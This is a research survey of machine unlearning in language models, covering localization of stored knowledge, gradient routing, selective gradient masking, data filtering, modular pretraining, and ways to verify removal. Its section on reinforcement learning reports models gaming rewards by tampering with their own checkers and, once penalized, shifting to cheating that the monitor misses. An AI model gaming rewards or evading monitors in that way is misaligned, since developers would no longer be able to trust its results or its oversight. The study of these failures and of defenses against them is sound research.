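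Like every prediction based on a single gradient, the score describes only the first small step, while unlearning takes hundreds and the weights change along the way. To deal with this, Qian and colleagues added a check at step 160 of 200 that could swap up to a tenth of the support for other groups. The gain on the *TOFU* variant was tiny, at 0.002 for NPO and 0.005 for SimNPO. The procedure could not do worse than leaving the support alone, because it kept the original support as a candidate and picked the winner by final score. This is weak evidence that maps of a model don't go out of date very quickly during a short unlearning run, at least when only a small part of the support is swapped late in the run.

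### Random supports on TOFU and on LACUNA

Qian and colleagues compared the Intervention Score with ten other ways of choosing a support, one of which was to choose at random. They scored each result by

$$J = \text{forgetting gain} - \text{collateral damage}.$$

The table shows how far each support fell short of the one chosen by Intervention Score, before any late swaps. A negative number means the support did better than that one. The results cover Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on the *TOFU* variant, with about six million weights in each support.

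| Support chosen by | Shortfall with NPO | Shortfall with SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRAIL (gradients) | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| FILA (relative Fisher information) | 0.001 | −0.006 |
| Random choice | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Activation patching on MLP blocks | 0.028 | 0.093 |
| Storage score | 0.031 | 0.157 |
| Activations, second MLP matrix | 0.038 | 0.144 |
| Activations | 0.039 | 0.150 |
| MemFlex | 0.093 | 0.205 |
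| Projected Causal | 0.109 | 0.127 |
| WAGLE | 0.134 | 0.293 |

The random support beat seven of the nine other baselines under both losses. The other two, GRAIL and FILA, beat it by less than 0.01, as did the Intervention Score. The methods that try to locate the knowledge, including the researchers' own storage score, did clearly worse than the random support. WAGLE came last under both losses even though it also weighs forgetting against usefulness, so balancing the two doesn't by itself produce a good support. Lee and colleagues had found that random value vectors beat three localization methods, and this result extends their finding to different models and more methods.

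Qian and colleagues ran the same comparison on LACUNA's 7B model, and the random support did badly. It ranked ninth of ten with NPO, scoring 5.11 against 6.54 for the best method, and last with SimNPO, scoring 1.04 against 1.75. Averaged over both losses, the scores were 4.19 for the Intervention Score, 4.06 for MemFlex and 3.07 for the random support. The first two are too close to separate reliably.

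So the choice of support can matter a good deal, but probably not because the better methods found more of the storage site. LACUNA's storage weights are scattered so evenly that every value vector contains about the same share of them. The planted changes may be larger in some vectors, and a good method could have detected this. But the support that Qian and colleagues chose by storage score ranked sixth of ten under both losses.

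The rankings also depended on the loss. Projected Causal, which selects weights by their estimated causal effect, came first with NPO and eighth with SimNPO, while FILA rose from eighth to second. With gradient difference, the order depended on which kind of personal detail the model had to forget. The researchers' method trailed Projected Causal by 7.1 points on average, almost entirely because of a 28.5-point gap on birth cities. Without birth cities the two were practically tied, and when the researchers repeated that comparison with new random seeds, Projected Causal was slightly ahead. A developer therefore couldn't assume that the best method in one of these tables would also be best for another task.

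### Forgetting now and resistance later

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because Qian and colleagues' score $J$ describes a model right after unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues' strongest claim concerns what an attacker can recover later. Boglioni and colleagues' results right after unlearning fit Qian and colleagues' view, since SimNPO and MemFlex could both make a model stop giving the planted details without concentrating their changes on the storage weights.

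| Study | Same loss at both sites | Equal number of weights | Retraining afterward | Advantage for the storage site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | None found |
| Qian and colleagues | Yes | About equal | No | None found |
| Boglioni and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Clear for email addresses, none over SimNPO for numerical details |

The example with two weights shows how both findings could be true. Unlearning spread over both weights gives $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, while unlearning at the storage site gives $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 0$. Both bring the output to 0, so a test right after the change can't distinguish them. Suppose later fine-tuning on something else returns $w_2$ to 0. The first model then outputs 1, which is half of the planted value, while the second still outputs 0. When other weights only cancel out a stored fact, changing them can bring it back,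 which can't happen if the fact has been removed from the weight that stored it.

If editing the storage site made forgotten details less likely to leak after retraining, that would be a good reason to locate it, but nobody has shown this cleanly in a language model. A test would apply gradient difference to LACUNA's storage weights in one model and to an equally large random set of other weights in a second, tuning both runs to forget equally well. Researchers would then retrain all the layers of both models on other people's details and compare how much of the forgotten information each leaks. Boglioni and colleagues have released the models and the masks, so other researchers could run the test without planting the details again.

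Such a test should also include a model that never learned the details. OracleGrad changes the right weights, but it still minimizes a loss defined on outputs, and it left some email addresses recoverable. Restricting the optimizer to the storage weights doesn't guarantee that it will remove the data from them. It may instead find a setting that only hides the answer.

### How closely planted knowledge resembles natural knowledge

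All of these experiments use knowledge that researchers deliberately put into a model. Whether the results carry over to knowledge learned in ordinary pretraining depends on whether models store both kinds in the same way.

In the most direct comparison of planted and natural memories, *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested five localization methods on both. For planted memories, they trained a sentence about something new into a random 1 or 0.1 percent of a model's value vectors and checked whether each method could find those vectors. For natural ones, they took passages that models had memorized in pretraining, switched off the neurons each method identified, and measured how much of the passage the model could still recite. The methods ranked in the same order on both tests, so planted knowledge seems to be a fair way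 to compare localization methods with each other.

Planted memories are a poor guide to how separate natural memories are. The best method, which learns to switch off many neurons together, found over 80 percent of the planted vectors in three of four models when the planting was most concentrated. On natural passages in a model with 6.9 billion weights, switching off the 0.5 percent of neurons it selected cut accuracy on the target passage by 57.7 percentage points, but also cut accuracy on other memorized passages by 14.7 points. Switching off random neurons lowered either accuracy by less than half a point. The damage to other passages often fell on related material. Erasing one mailing address in GPT-2 XL harmed the model's memory of others, and erasing quotations from poems, Shakespeare or the Bible affected other such quotations. Chang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the method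 was imprecise or the model used the same neurons for several passages.

They also found that natural memories are spread over many layers. Switching off neurons across 47 of GPT-2 XL's layers erased much more of a passage than switching off the same number in a single layer. The one exception was the first layer, where switching off neurons also badly damaged the other passages. This study concerns word-for-word recitation, and a fact that a model can state in many ways may be stored differently.

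Probes give mixed evidence on whether planted knowledge resembles naturally learned knowledge inside a model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers trained a probe to recognize text a model had memorized in pretraining. When they quickly fine-tuned secret strings into the same model, the probe scored them at chance, 0.500, at every depth but one, where it reached 0.521. The model had only 70 million weights, so the result may not hold for larger models. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports more success with facts implanted by training on synthetic documents. Even when researchers made the probe's task easier, all the false facts in one category and some in another still passed as genuine knowledge. Where the probe did identify an implanted fact, it may have detected the style of the documents, which used more words for surprise than ordinary web text.

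Unlearning may also work differently on fine-tuned facts than on pretrained knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, argues that fine-tuned synthetic facts are relatively isolated, so running the fine-tuning in reverse may be enough to undo them. Pretrained knowledge may be much more entangled with knowledge worth keeping. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) offers some support for this. NPO and SimNPO disturbed closely related text little when the target had been fine-tuned into the model, but far more when the target was hazardous knowledge from pretraining. The comparison isn't perfect, because the related text in the fine-tuning case shared more of its important weights with general English than with the text to be forgotten.

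How a model learned a planted fact affects how hard the fact is to unlearn. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on the same facts in different wordings and arrangements. Individual facts were much harder to unlearn when they shared a passage with facts the model had to keep. The researchers recommend teaching each fact in several paraphrases and separating material that may later need to be removed.

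LACUNA is closer to natural learning than most of these experiments. It introduced its personal data during continued pretraining, in many styles and mixed with billions of tokens of ordinary text. But the masks required each text about an invented person to belong to a single group, so the forget and retain groups never shared a passage, and the two sets of data could not be stored in the same weights. Memories formed in ordinary training apparently do share weights, so OracleGrad's results probably overstate what a perfect map of the storage site would achieve in an ordinary model, particularly how well it would spare related knowledge.

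## Confining knowledge to removable parameters during training

Boglioni and colleagues chose in advance where LACUNA's models would store personal data, to score unlearning methods against a known answer. A developer could do the same to remove unwanted knowledge, by confining it to designated weights during training and then deleting those weights. This approach, training-time localization, lets the developer choose the storage site instead of searching for it. LACUNA's masks wouldn't be enough for this, because setting the storage weights to zero would probably have damaged the model's other abilities too. For a clean deletion, the unwanted knowledge has to be only in the designated weights, and the rest of the model has to work without them.

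### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the technique behind most of this work. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by masks that depend on the example, so the developer decides which part of the network learns from which text. The whole network still takes part in each prediction. In a talk also called *Gradient Routing*, Alex Turner, one of the inventors, described the strategy as letting the learning happen but trying to control where it happens.

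To remove knowledge, Cloud and colleagues used three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons, with random weights, to some of the model's layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch. On selected words in the forget set, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, even below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

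One experiment applied routing to a model with 28 million weights, using a collection of children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When every such story was labeled, discarding those stories and retraining removed the knowledge most durably. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the knowledge than discarding did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

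A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, gave a weaker result. The researchers routed just 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the deletion was not selective at first. The researchers then briefly trained the model on general text to repair it and retrained it on two virology documents. Its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. That gap is small, but it was almost as large on words outside the list of 20, so the neurons had learned more about virology than the researchers had routed to them.

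### Which weights learn from which text

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They designate a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer as forget weights and the rest of the model as retain weights. A classifier labels training text as belonging to the unwanted subject or to other subjects when it is confident, and the remaining text stays unlabeled.

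| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as unwanted | All weights active | Gradients of the retain weights set to zero | Forget weights |
| Labeled as harmless | Forget weights set to zero | Normal | Retain weights |
| Unlabeled | All weights active | Normal | All |

On unwanted text, the model uses all its weights to predict the next word, but training updates only the forget weights. On harmless text, the model runs without the forget weights, so it learns to work without them. This text doesn't change the forget weights, because no signal passes through them. After training, the developer permanently sets them to zero.

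Cloud and colleagues had instead masked the gradients of activations. This stops the error signal at the masked neurons, which changes what other parts of the network learn, and it still lets unwanted text change the second matrix of each MLP block. SGTM computes every gradient as usual and discards the ones for the retain weights just before the update. In a test with bilingual stories, SGTM preserved more of the wanted language and removed more of the unwanted one than the older method did, however many labels were missing.

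### Absorption

If all unwanted text were labeled, a developer could leave it out of training. The case for routing therefore depends on unlabeled text, which can change any weight in the model. Cloud and colleagues proposed that much of what the model learns from this text still ends up in the designated weights, an effect they call absorption. Labeled examples build features in the designated weights. Those features then help predict related unlabeled text, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so those weights don't learn the same features.

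Researchers routed only the word "California" to a single entry of a model's residual stream. That entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. This was an early hint that routing one word can also affect where a model represents related words.

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a model with two weights. Its output is $r + f$, both weights start at 0, and the correct output is 1. A share $p$ of the examples has labels and changes only $f$, while the rest change both weights equally. So for every unit that $f$ gains, $r$ gains $1 - p$, and learning stops when they add up to 1:

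$$f = \frac{1}{2 - p}, \qquad r = \frac{1 - p}{2 - p}.$$

If 80 percent of the examples have labels, $f$ ends at 0.83 and $r$ at 0.17, so deleting $f$ leaves an output of 0.17. A developer who instead discards the labeled examples and trains on the rest for long enough gets an output of 1. In this example, the early growth of $f$ doesn't increase its share of later updates. Absorption could be stronger in a real network if features already in the designated weights increase those weights' share of each later update.

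Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge ends up outside the designated weights. They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the designated weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 percent had leaked. Leakage stayed at or below about 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabeled, and it fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million weights. When a developer filters the data instead, leakage is 100 percent by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

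They also measured how much unlabeled examples change each set of weights. In the forget weights, Spanish text caused much larger relative changes than English text, as absorption predicts. In the retain weights, the two languages caused changes of nearly the same size, which fits less well, and Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. The model in this test had also learned from perfect labels, so the results show which weights unlabeled examples change once the forget weights hold the knowledge, but not how the knowledge gets there when many labels are wrong. Spanish is also easy to separate from English, since it mostly has its own words.

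### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which mislabels some articles. The forget weights were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. For comparison, they also trained models on filtered text. A weak filter dropped biology articles, and a strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

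They express each result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 percent means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38 percent less computation. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

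Elsewhere, the paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 6 percent. The filtered models have negative penalties because the computation saved by filtering went toward training on more general text. SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the neighboring subjects than the strict filter did, but the weak filter removed nearly as much biology and kept far more of the neighboring subjects. Shilov and colleagues base their case for SGTM on the whole course of training, during which SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter at any given loss on the neighboring subjects.

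In the relearning test, the researchers retrained every weight on a mixture of biology and other text until the loss on biology matched that of a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| Method | Biology text needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so restoring that knowledge after SGTM took roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the original training. This looks much more like relearning the subject than uncovering hidden knowledge.

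But SGTM was no harder to reverse than strict filtering. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, so that all the models were equally good at general knowledge, SGTM did about as well as the weak filter. Its loss on biology even fell faster at first, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. Deleting the forget weights is therefore about as robust as never training on the labeled text. SGTM's advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labeling errors. In the bilingual test, filtering matched SGTM's forgetting only when the filter caught every piece of Spanish.

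RMU altered a finished model that had learned biology throughout its weights, whereas SGTM kept most of biology out of the retained weights from the start of training. The gap between 13 and 92 million tokens therefore also doesn't measure the value of changing the right weights.

### Leaving the text out

Filtering the training data is the obvious alternative, and researchers have tested it on larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The simplest version of their filter removes every document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the documents. Another version passes those documents to a small classifier, which decides which ones to remove. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation,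 and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the kind of text removed from their training data. That is more than ten times what safeguards applied after training could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, and it failed quickly even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same retraining didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

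Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt, and SGTM probably doesn't either. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage with the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the models resisted retraining combined with passages in the prompt.

The other weakness of filtering is that it discards harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flags are hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduce this waste by filtering individual tokens. The model still trains on the rest of the document but learns nothing from the flagged tokens, and a stricter version also hides them from the model. Rathi and Radford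 tested this by removing medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion weights. With the stricter version, the largest model was only as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents filtered, it matched an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Restoring the medical knowledge also took 13 times as much retraining after token filtering as after RMU.

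This weakens part of the case for routing. SGTM beat filters that drop whole articles partly because articles on medicine or chemistry contain passages of biology. A filter that works word by word can remove those passages and keep the rest. But Rathi and Radford found that labeling errors make filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by flagging more text, though this also removes more harmless text. They report that even a poor classifier can work this way if the training run is large enough.

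### Modules for subjects and for single articles

With filtering, a company that wants to give virologists a model that knows virology, and everyone else a model that doesn't, would have to train two models. SGTM's standard settings don't solve this. The Wikipedia model was already bad at biology before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85 percent, because so few weights had been allowed to learn it. When Shilov and colleagues relaxed the masks, the penalty was 30 percent before the deletion and 88 percent after it.

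Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method called GRAM that gives each sensitive subject its own small module beside the MLP block in every layer. In their main test, a model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Text on a subject always trained that subject's module, and about half the time it also trained the rest of the network. Because each of the four modules can be switched on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

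With complete labels, each version came close to a model trained on filtered text. So did a simpler method that trains the model on filtered text and then adds a LoRA adapter for each subject, although the adapters worked less well when several were active at once. The methods differed when half of the training text had no labels. On the subjects they were supposed to lack, the filtered models still performed as well as an ordinary model does after 85 percent of its training. The figure was also 85 percent for the adapter method and 60 percent for GRAM, so GRAM kept out more of the knowledge but still retained much of it.

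Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, apply the idea to single documents. They trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines which 100 neurons from the pool are active while the model processes it. A fact found in only one article ends up in that article's 100 neurons, because training on other articles changes them less often than it changes the shared ones. Facts that many articles repeat end up in the shared neurons. The researchers don't need to label the facts unique to an article or mask gradients by hand.

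To unlearn an article, the developer stops activating its neurons. In the tests, the model then lost the facts that a model retrained without the article also lacked, and kept the facts that the retrained model still got right. Negative preference optimization damaged facts shared with related articles about as fast as facts unique to the target article.

The researchers tested relearning in a second model, whose training data included the Harry Potter books as one source. They switched off the neurons for the books, retrained the model on part of the text, and measured its loss on the rest. It relearned the books at the same rate as a model that had never seen them, whereas ten retraining steps were enough to reverse unlearning by negative preference optimization.

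Switching neurons off leaves the weights in place, so it offers no protection once someone can download the model. The developer can permanently set an article's neurons to zero, but all the articles share one pool of neurons, and each deletion removes 1.25 percent of it. After about 55 deletions, the remaining articles would have lost half of their neurons on average. Ghosal and colleagues tested switching neurons off, but did not test the effect of accumulated deletions.

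### Cheating in reinforcement learning

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applied routing to a behavior instead of a body of knowledge. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Models often find ways to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A monitor can catch some of this, but if the developer penalizes what the monitor catches, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

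Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles. The model submits both a solution and the program that checks it, so it can cheat by tampering with the checker. Their monitor detected only one kind of tampering, replacing the checker with one that accepts anything. They froze the original model and added two small adapters, a retain adapter and a forget adapter, to each MLP block. Flagged attempts updated only the forget adapter, with double strength, while all other attempts updated both. The researchers also trained the retain adapter alone on separate coding problems that left no room for cheating. After training, they deleted the forget adapter.

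| Training method | Attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for detected cheating | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| Two adapters with routing, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the cheating that the monitor could detect, but the model switched to removing one of the checker's rules. With routing, the share of puzzles solved honestly rose from 60.2 to 79.2 percent according to one table, though the text gives a gain of about 16 points.

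Absorption probably contributed little to this result. While both adapters were active, the model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38 percent of attempts, and no other kind of cheating developed. Ward and colleagues attribute this to the fact that detectable cheating already earned full reward, which left little to gain from alternatives. They consider their evidence for absorption weak, and in exploratory runs they didn't find the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behavior during training and drops the request afterward, also works. It did at least as well as routing in a version where only half of the puzzles allowed cheating.

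That explanation can't account for a second experiment, in which Qwen3-32B learned from a fixed set of recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and a fifth of those had labels. The finished model never cheated on 99 tasks, even when a prompt told it to. With the same prompt, a model trained only on the honest sessions cheated about 30 percent of the time, and the two adapters without routing did so about 80 percent of the time. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the differences mostly disappeared without the prompt.

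### What has to be settled in advance

All of these methods require the developer to decide, before the model learns something, whether it might need to be removed. For misbehavior, the developer can decide late, since Ward and colleagues added their adapters to a finished model. For knowledge from pretraining, the decision comes before the most expensive part of development. A company can plan to remove virology, but it can't foresee every private person who will ask it to delete a news story. Ghosal and colleagues come closest to solving this by treating every article as removable, but they have no way to handle a request that doesn't match the units they chose, such as one for everything about a person who appears in a hundred articles. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) groups the training text automatically and gives each group its own block of weights, so no one has to choose subjects by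 hand.

The models are also small. The largest one to learn its knowledge under routing had five billion weights, a tiny fraction of what the leading models have. Encouragingly, GRAM stayed close to filtering from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both removed more as the models grew. But Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and they measured success by how well the models predict text. They don't know how instruction tuning would affect the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it hasn't used the method in any production model and may never do so.

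Entangled knowledge is a deeper problem, since much of what a weapon maker needs to know is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can remove a narrower part of this knowledge than filtering could, while Anthropic thinks some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate by any method. The Wikipedia experiment shows the problem on a small scale, with a 38 percent penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Separation also fails when a model learns about a forbidden subject from permitted text. In one of Roland and colleagues' tests with children's stories, a filtered model did as well on a topic it had never seen as an ordinary model did 65 percent of the way through training. A capable model may be able to work out still more. A reader of Roland and colleagues' online summary asked whether removal would still help against models that can rederive what is missing,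 and one answer was that rederiving it at least takes an attacker a lot of computation.

### Vindication or concession

The success of these methods supports part of the case for locating knowledge first. When the deleted weights are the source of the knowledge, retraining on part of the material doesn't bring back the rest. The Harry Potter test shows this more directly than any experiment on a conventionally trained language model.

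The same researchers are pessimistic about finding such weights after training. Cloud and colleagues call it "very challenging" to identify the right part of a finished network, and suggest this is one reason pruned models relearn so quickly. Ghosal and colleagues recommend designing a model for unlearning instead of trying to add that ability after training. In practice, both groups concede most of what skeptics of localization claim about existing models.

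Filtering the training data is just as durable, and it doesn't require designating any weights. With both filtering and routing, the weights left in the final model learned little or nothing from the unwanted text. Knowing where the knowledge is stored matters because it lets the developer train on text that may be mislabeled and still discard most of what the model learned from it.

It remains unclear why deletion works much less well in ordinary models. As in Chang and colleagues' experiments, the localization method may be imprecise, or the weights may be shared. Testing the method on an SGTM model whose forget weights are still in place could help distinguish these explanations, because that model's storage site is known and removable. If the method finds the site, but the weights it selects in an ordinary model can't be deleted cleanly, the more likely obstacle is how ordinary training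 stores knowledge. If it misses the site in the SGTM model, the problem is the method.

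## Checking whether knowledge is gone

A developer who has confined a model's knowledge of a subject to certain weights, and then deleted those weights, has good reason to think the knowledge is gone. After most other weight interventions, the developer has to test whether it is gone, and the right test depends on what "gone" means.

### Three meanings of "removed"

The weakest meaning of "gone" is that the model never produces the knowledge, which a filter on its output can achieve without changing any weights. A stronger meaning is that nobody can recover the knowledge within a stated limit on prompts, computation or retraining data. The strictest is exact unlearning, which requires the altered model to be indistinguishable from one that never trained on the data.

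A model can meet the strictest standard and still fail the weakest, because a model that was never trained on a person's birthplace may still predict the city correctly from the person's surname and employer.

European regulators judge whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous largely by how difficult the data is to extract. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) accepts that such data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. For the model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could obtain a person's data from it must be insignificant, given "all the means reasonably likely to be used". Those means depend on cost, time and available technology, so a model that passes today could fail once extraction gets easier.

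A model trained without the data to be forgotten is rarely available for comparison, so *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes a test of statistical independence instead. Showing that a model falls short of exact unlearning can be much easier than showing that it succeeds. A model never trained on the data should show no signs of unlearning, but *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that a simple classifier can detect such signs in an unlearned language model's outputs, even when the prompts are unrelated to the forget set.

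### What prompting can show

If one prompt makes a model output a phone number that was supposed to be removed, the model still has it, because it would be very unlikely to produce the number by chance. Failing to find such a prompt is much weaker evidence that the number is gone. If 1,000 random test prompts produce no leak, a tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of similar prompts would produce one. But attackers don't choose prompts at random, and they need only one that works out of about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

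The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) tells authorities that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Some tests are also weak evidence of deletion. Membership inference tests try to tell from a model's behavior whether a record was in its training data, and developers sometimes take a success rate near 50 percent as a sign of deletion. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, a report the board commissioned, objects that a well-built model may resist this attack before any data is deleted.

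Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove that testing more inputs can't guarantee that a skill is gone. They study small networks with continuous inputs, where an edit is supposed to keep a skill's output at or below zero throughout some region. For any finite set of test inputs, they can construct an edited network that passes every test and still has the skill elsewhere in the region.

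The construction hides the skill between test points. Choose an interval from $c-w$ to $c+w$ that contains none of them, and add three neurons that together compute

$$t(x) = \beta\,[\rho(x-c+w) - 2\rho(x-c) + \rho(x-c-w)], \qquad \rho(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

This function is zero outside the interval and rises to $\beta w$ in the middle. The next step is to lower the skill's output by $\beta w/2$ everywhere. With $w = 0.0006$ and $\beta = 1{,}000$, the output is −0.3 at every test point but positive in a band 0.0006 wide, where it reaches +0.3. In their demonstration, a grid of 40,401 test points missed a band of this width.

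Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help if the tester follows fixed rules. The theorem doesn't cover testers who both adapt and randomize, but plain random sampling is unlikely to hit a small enough pocket.

Ordinary training can produce such pockets by accident. Among 160 trained networks with four or five inputs, Uddin and colleagues found three in which the skill survived somewhere, even though a full grid and 1,000 random tests failed to detect it. Two million more random points also missed the pockets, so each probably fills less than 1.5 millionths of the input space. At that size, 1,000 random tests would miss a pocket more than 99.8 percent of the time.

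Prompts are made of separate tokens, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a language model. A tester could try every prompt up to a certain length, but there are $10^{94}$ of them, too many to test in practice. The theorem also shows only that hidden pockets are possible. Evidence that language models still hold knowledge after unlearning comes from adversarial prompts and retraining.

### What a relearning test measures

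Deeb and Roger's relearning test can reveal knowledge that no test prompt brought out. But if the removed facts don't come back, the tester knows only that this attempt to recover them failed.

The test measures how much text it takes to recover the knowledge. The result is an upper limit, because a more skilled attacker might need less. To tell whether recovery is faster than learning from scratch, the tester also needs a model that was never trained on that knowledge, and for a large model, someone would have to pay to train it.

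Prompting can't replace this test. Uddin and colleagues cite a proof that fixed tests of a model's outputs can't distinguish a robust model from one in which a single harmless fine-tuning update would reactivate hidden behavior.

### Forged training records

Another approach is to ask whether the final weights could have come from training without the deleted data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this can't work because different data can produce the same weights.

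Different training batches can change a model in exactly the same way. Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, and its loss on an example $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The gradient for a batch is $\theta$ minus the average of the examples, so a batch containing 2 and 4 changes the weight exactly as much as one containing 1 and 5. If the person who supplied the 4 asks for its deletion, the developer can leave the model unchanged, produce a record that lists 1 and 5, and deny ever having used the 4.

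Thudi and colleagues call this forging. Large batches make it easier, because their average gradients vary less. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient of a batch of $b$ random examples, $\mu$ its expected value and $\sigma^2$ the total variance for a single example, then

$$P(\lVert \bar g - \mu \rVert \ge \varepsilon) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $b = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.01. The average gradients of two independent batches will then be within 0.2 of each other at least 98 percent of the time.

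They tried this on a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits. For each step that had used a particular image, they sampled many batches without it and kept the one that came closest to reproducing the recorded update. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were within about $10^{-6}$ of the recorded ones. So even a log of every intermediate model and every batch may not be enough to prove that the developer left the image out. They conclude that an auditor can verify only that the developer ran a particular algorithm designed for outside inspection.

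Researchers who replied dispute how easily a forger could escape detection. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different weights because of rounding, and a forged batch has to reproduce the original weights equally closely. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the errors from rounding and from forgery. They found that the errors in existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than rounding could explain, so a verifier who recomputed the steps would notice them. Baluta and colleagues had argued for accepting no error at all, but Suliman and colleagues consider this realistic only when the original hardware and software are available.

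Exact forgery also looks difficult. Many batches can share a gradient if their entries can be any real numbers, but Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a matching batch of valid images is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under an assumption about the data distribution, that a randomly drawn example has almost no chance of being a forgery unless someone has engineered the data.

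A complete log is therefore better evidence than Thudi and colleagues' experiment suggests, though they said stricter verification might catch their attack. All of the replies need the log as well as the final weights, and the log is enormous for a large model. Storing a trillion weights at two bytes each takes two terabytes, so saving the model after each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. A verifier could check a sample of the steps, but only if the developer had kept them.

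Forging matters more to someone who wants to know whether a developer used a record than to someone who only wants to prevent anyone from extracting it. If ordinary training on other people's data would have produced the same weights, no one can learn much about the missing record from those weights. But if a model can recite a phone number, training without that number is very unlikely to have produced the same weights.

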